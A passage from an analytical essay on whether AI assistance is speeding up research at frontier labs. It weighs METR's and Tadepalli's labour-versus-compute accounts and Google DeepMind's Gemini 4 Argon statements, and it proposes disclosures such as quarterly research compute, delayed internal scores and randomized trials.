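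The result also depends on the exponents. If they were 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would still account for 72 of METR's 80 percentage points even with a full response. Tadepalli replies that Epoch AI's spending estimates support a lower exponent for labour, because laboratories spend less on staff than on research compute. If laboratories spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. But spending may not have reached that balance during a period of rapid change, and fixed exponents may not describe how labour and compute combine when either grows several-fold.

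A reliable measurement of researchers' productivity would help to decide between the two accounts. The following estimates assume that methods are improving three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range, and ignore other causes and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If research compute rose in step with AI's help, AI must have made labour only 3 times as productive. If research compute stayed on its old trend, AI must have made labour about 7.4 times as productive (3^(1/0.55)). The staff estimate of 12 is closer to the second figure, but it comes from the informal poll that METR distrusted.

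METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic expanded its research compute only because AI had made more experiments worthwhile, neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with all 80 per cent. But predicting what would happen if a government limited research compute and still allowed AI assistance requires Tadepalli's split. The AI Futures Project has proposed such limits, and Tadepalli argues that they look more effective if compute caused much of the acceleration. The choice between these questions, which also arose with the sponsor who buys a cluster because of a method's early success, can nearly halve AI's share here even if everyone agrees on what happened.

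### Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..."). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

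The two companies' accounts could both be true. Anthropic may get more help from AI, or it may have had more room to catch up. Their indices may also contain different tests. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on its own. If AI research has improved these skills most, an index that gives them more weight will show a greater acceleration.

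Google's figures also show why the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of its contribution. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In its July analysis, METR asks how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. The answer depends on how much of the researcher's work was writing code to begin with. A laboratory could automate most of its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to choose the next one.

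Google DeepMind's explanation of Argon is no easier to check than Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. More compute could mean a larger training run, more experiments or more computation for each answer, and each would be a different cause. If AI assistance made extra experiments worthwhile, Tadepalli's problem applies here too. In an interview published later, on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026). About a month earlier, the company had reported no significant acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may have meant newer models, but outsiders can't reconcile the two statements without figures for each model.

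### The disclosures that would help most

The most useful addition to METR's assessment would be Anthropic's research compute for each quarter since early 2024, excluding final training runs and customer use. Faster growth after October 2025 would support Tadepalli's objection, while growth at the old rate would remove most of it. The company could publish the figures relative to the first quarter, which would show the rate of growth without revealing how many chips it owns. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee AI agents. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of all three, but figures for earlier quarters are also needed to show whether growth changed.

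Developers could also publish scores for internal models, with dates, after a delay. Mythos Preview looked like a one-off jump until METR included unreleased models. An outside group should run some of the tests and keep the questions private, so that a company can't tune its models to them.

A laboratory could estimate AI's contribution directly by randomly assigning its newest model to some research projects and a year-old one to others, giving both groups the same compute and comparing the results. Some projects would move more slowly for a few months, which would hurt a company in a race. The experiment would also miss benefits that spread between projects, such as a better tool that everybody uses. But it would be far more informative than a poll, especially one that doesn't define what it measures. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*,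 Greenblatt suggests a definition. AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

A developer of reasoning models could supply the missing evidence with an ordinary ablation, releasing scores for the same pretrained model with and without reinforcement learning, at several sizes and with a fixed amount of compute per answer. This would separate the effect of reinforcement learning, the imported technique, from the effect of using more compute per answer, which Ho and Berg could not do from published scores.

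Companies will keep some of this secret, so the wording of their conclusions matters too. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic could have published the central estimate and its range without revealing research secrets, and readers would have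 known how close the company was to the threshold.
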